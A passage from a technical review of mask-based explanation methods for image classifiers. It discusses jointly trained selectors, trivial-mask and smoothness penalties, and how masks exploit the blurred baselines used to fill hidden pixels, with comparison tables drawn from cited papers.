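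The benchmark used 6,000 forward and backward passes per image, which took about 49 seconds on the paper's graphics card. A run with 600 passes took 4.9 seconds and did better on the 10% test (79.6% against 73.1% on the same 100 images). The paper's explanation is that longer runs produce sparser masks, which leave more of the top 10% unranked.

### Predictors that select their own regions

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, instead make region selection part of the classifier by training a selector and a classifier together. The selector chooses regions, and the classifier receives only those regions. The loss rewards a correct label and penalises selections that cover more than a fraction $\tau$ of the image. During training $\tau$ varies at random between 0.05 and 1. For a new image, the method raises $\tau$ step by step until the classifier is confident enough.

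This method uses ordinary SLIC superpixels as its regions. It learns which superpixels to select and which tend to belong together, but not their boundaries.

Its explanations also describe a new classifier. A hospital that wants to know whether its existing network relies on a mark in the corner of its scans can't find out by training a second network on the same scans, because the two networks may differ in whether they use the mark. The same objection applies to the Sum-of-Parts method of You and colleagues, whose scores explain its combined model and not the original network.

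This is a reasonable trade for someone who can replace the classifier. Hidden regions are absent from the new classifier's input, so no surrogate can misrepresent it. But a selector can still encode the answer in the shape of its mask, a shortcut described in earlier work that Vandenhirtz and Vogt cite. In an extreme case, the selector could show the top left corner for every cat and the top right corner for every dog, and a classifier trained with it would learn to predict the class from which corner is shown. The earlier work prevents this by training the classifier on random masks.

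DAX could have the same problem, because its student trains together with the mask network. The Explainer, AHA and SEAMS have the advantage of keeping the classifier frozen, so it can't learn such a code.

### Trivial masks and the penalties against them

A mask of 1 everywhere preserves any output perfectly, so every method that rewards preservation must also favor masks that hide part of the image. The usual way is to penalize the sum of the mask values, as DAX does.

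This penalty works when the classifier is frozen, but when the student can adapt, the penalty can fall without the mask locating anything. If the mask drops from 1 to 0.01 everywhere, the penalty falls by 99%, yet the student can produce the same outputs as before by multiplying its first-layer weights by 100. DAX's published masks do pick out objects, so training doesn't normally end this way, but the printed loss doesn't rule it out. The complement term blocks some uniform masks. For instance, if the mask is 0.5 everywhere, the student receives the same image from the mask and its complement, so it can't match the classifier on only one of them.

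Dimming can mislead people even when the classifier is frozen. Vandenhirtz and Vogt show three ways to mask 80% of an image with similar predictive performance. One darkens pixels until a person can hardly see them, another keeps an evenly spaced pattern of pixels, and the third selects whole superpixels. Only the third is informative, so they argue for masks that turn whole regions fully on or off.

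The evenly spaced pattern also affects evaluation. In a control experiment with ViT-S/16, Trędowicz and colleagues kept a random 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their neighbours. The correct class still had an average probability of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS and 28.3% for integrated gradients. The scattered pixels let the filling procedure rebuild much of the picture, so a map with scattered high scores has an advantage on this test even if those pixels aren't evidence for the class. SEAMS's large lead over other attribution methods is therefore much less impressive, since it beats random pixels by only 7 points.

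Smoothness penalties discourage such patterns. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which for an on/off mask gives the length of its boundary. A mask that shows 20% of a 224 by 224 image keeps about 10,000 pixels. If none of them touch, the boundary is about 40,000 pixel edges long, while a square of the same area has a boundary of 400.

However, the penalty also discourages masks that fit thin evidence. A scratch 100 pixels long and one pixel wide has a boundary of 202 pixel edges, while a 10 by 10 square with the same area has 40. A strong penalty may round off the scratch or remove it. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) describes the same trade-off in early work on masks. Fong and Vedaldi, who first found explanations by optimising a mask, got artefacts when they left the mask unrestricted, so they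 optimised a low-resolution mask and penalised its total variation. A later method fixes the mask's area but produces extremely smooth shapes.

Trivial masks are useful controls. Stalder and colleagues included a mask that shows the whole image when they compared masks with object outlines. The table gives mean IoU in percent.

| Mask | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
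|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 33.7 | 33.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.8 | 30.8 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| Explainer | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.6 | 27.4 |

With ResNet-50, the Explainer scored only 0.5 points above the whole-image mask on VOC and scored below it on COCO. Its masks look much more like objects than these scores suggest, but the scores don't support the paper's claim that its attributions approach object segmentation.

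A mask network can also ignore the class. According to *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), a network that always received the correct label during training learned to mask the main object whatever label it received. The paper's solution was to supply a false label some of the time and apply only the size penalty in those cases, which trained the network to return an empty mask. This makes the masks class-specific, but it assumes that an image contains no evidence for an absent class, which is false for the images a classifier gets wrong.

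### Masks that exploit the baseline

A search for the smallest sufficient mask will leave out evidence that the baseline already gives the classifier. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the image that still shows green below and blue above, the mask doesn't need to include the field or the sky. The explanation then omits them, even though the classifier still receives their colors.

SEAMS shows how large this effect can be. It replaces hidden pixels with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a distorted version of the image, intended to stop the mask from relying on the blur. Trędowicz and colleagues evaluated ten masks, first with the blurred copy and then with plain grey.

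| Image | Class probability, blurred surroundings | Class probability, grey surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 0.934 | 0.682 |
| Spaniel | 0.932 | 0.341 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 1.000 | 0.261 |
| Carousel | 0.968 | 0.967 |

The visible pixels alone were enough for the carousel, but for the coucal they were enough only with the blur. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the gap measures how much a mask relies on the blurred context, and say that the region is sufficient only together with what replaces the rest of the image.

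The distorted image probably does little to prevent this by the end of the search. Its share of a fully hidden pixel equals the budget $\alpha$, which averaged 0.017 for these masks, so the hidden area is more than 98% blur. Fixing the distorted image's share independently of the budget would be a simple test of whether it helps.

Grey surroundings aren't neutral either. It is safer to vary the baseline during the search, so that the search can't rely on any single replacement. The 2017 method used a blurred copy half the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise, and its masks improved greatly. This would also work for a method with access only to the classifier's outputs, because it can choose the replacement for each masked copy before running the classifier.
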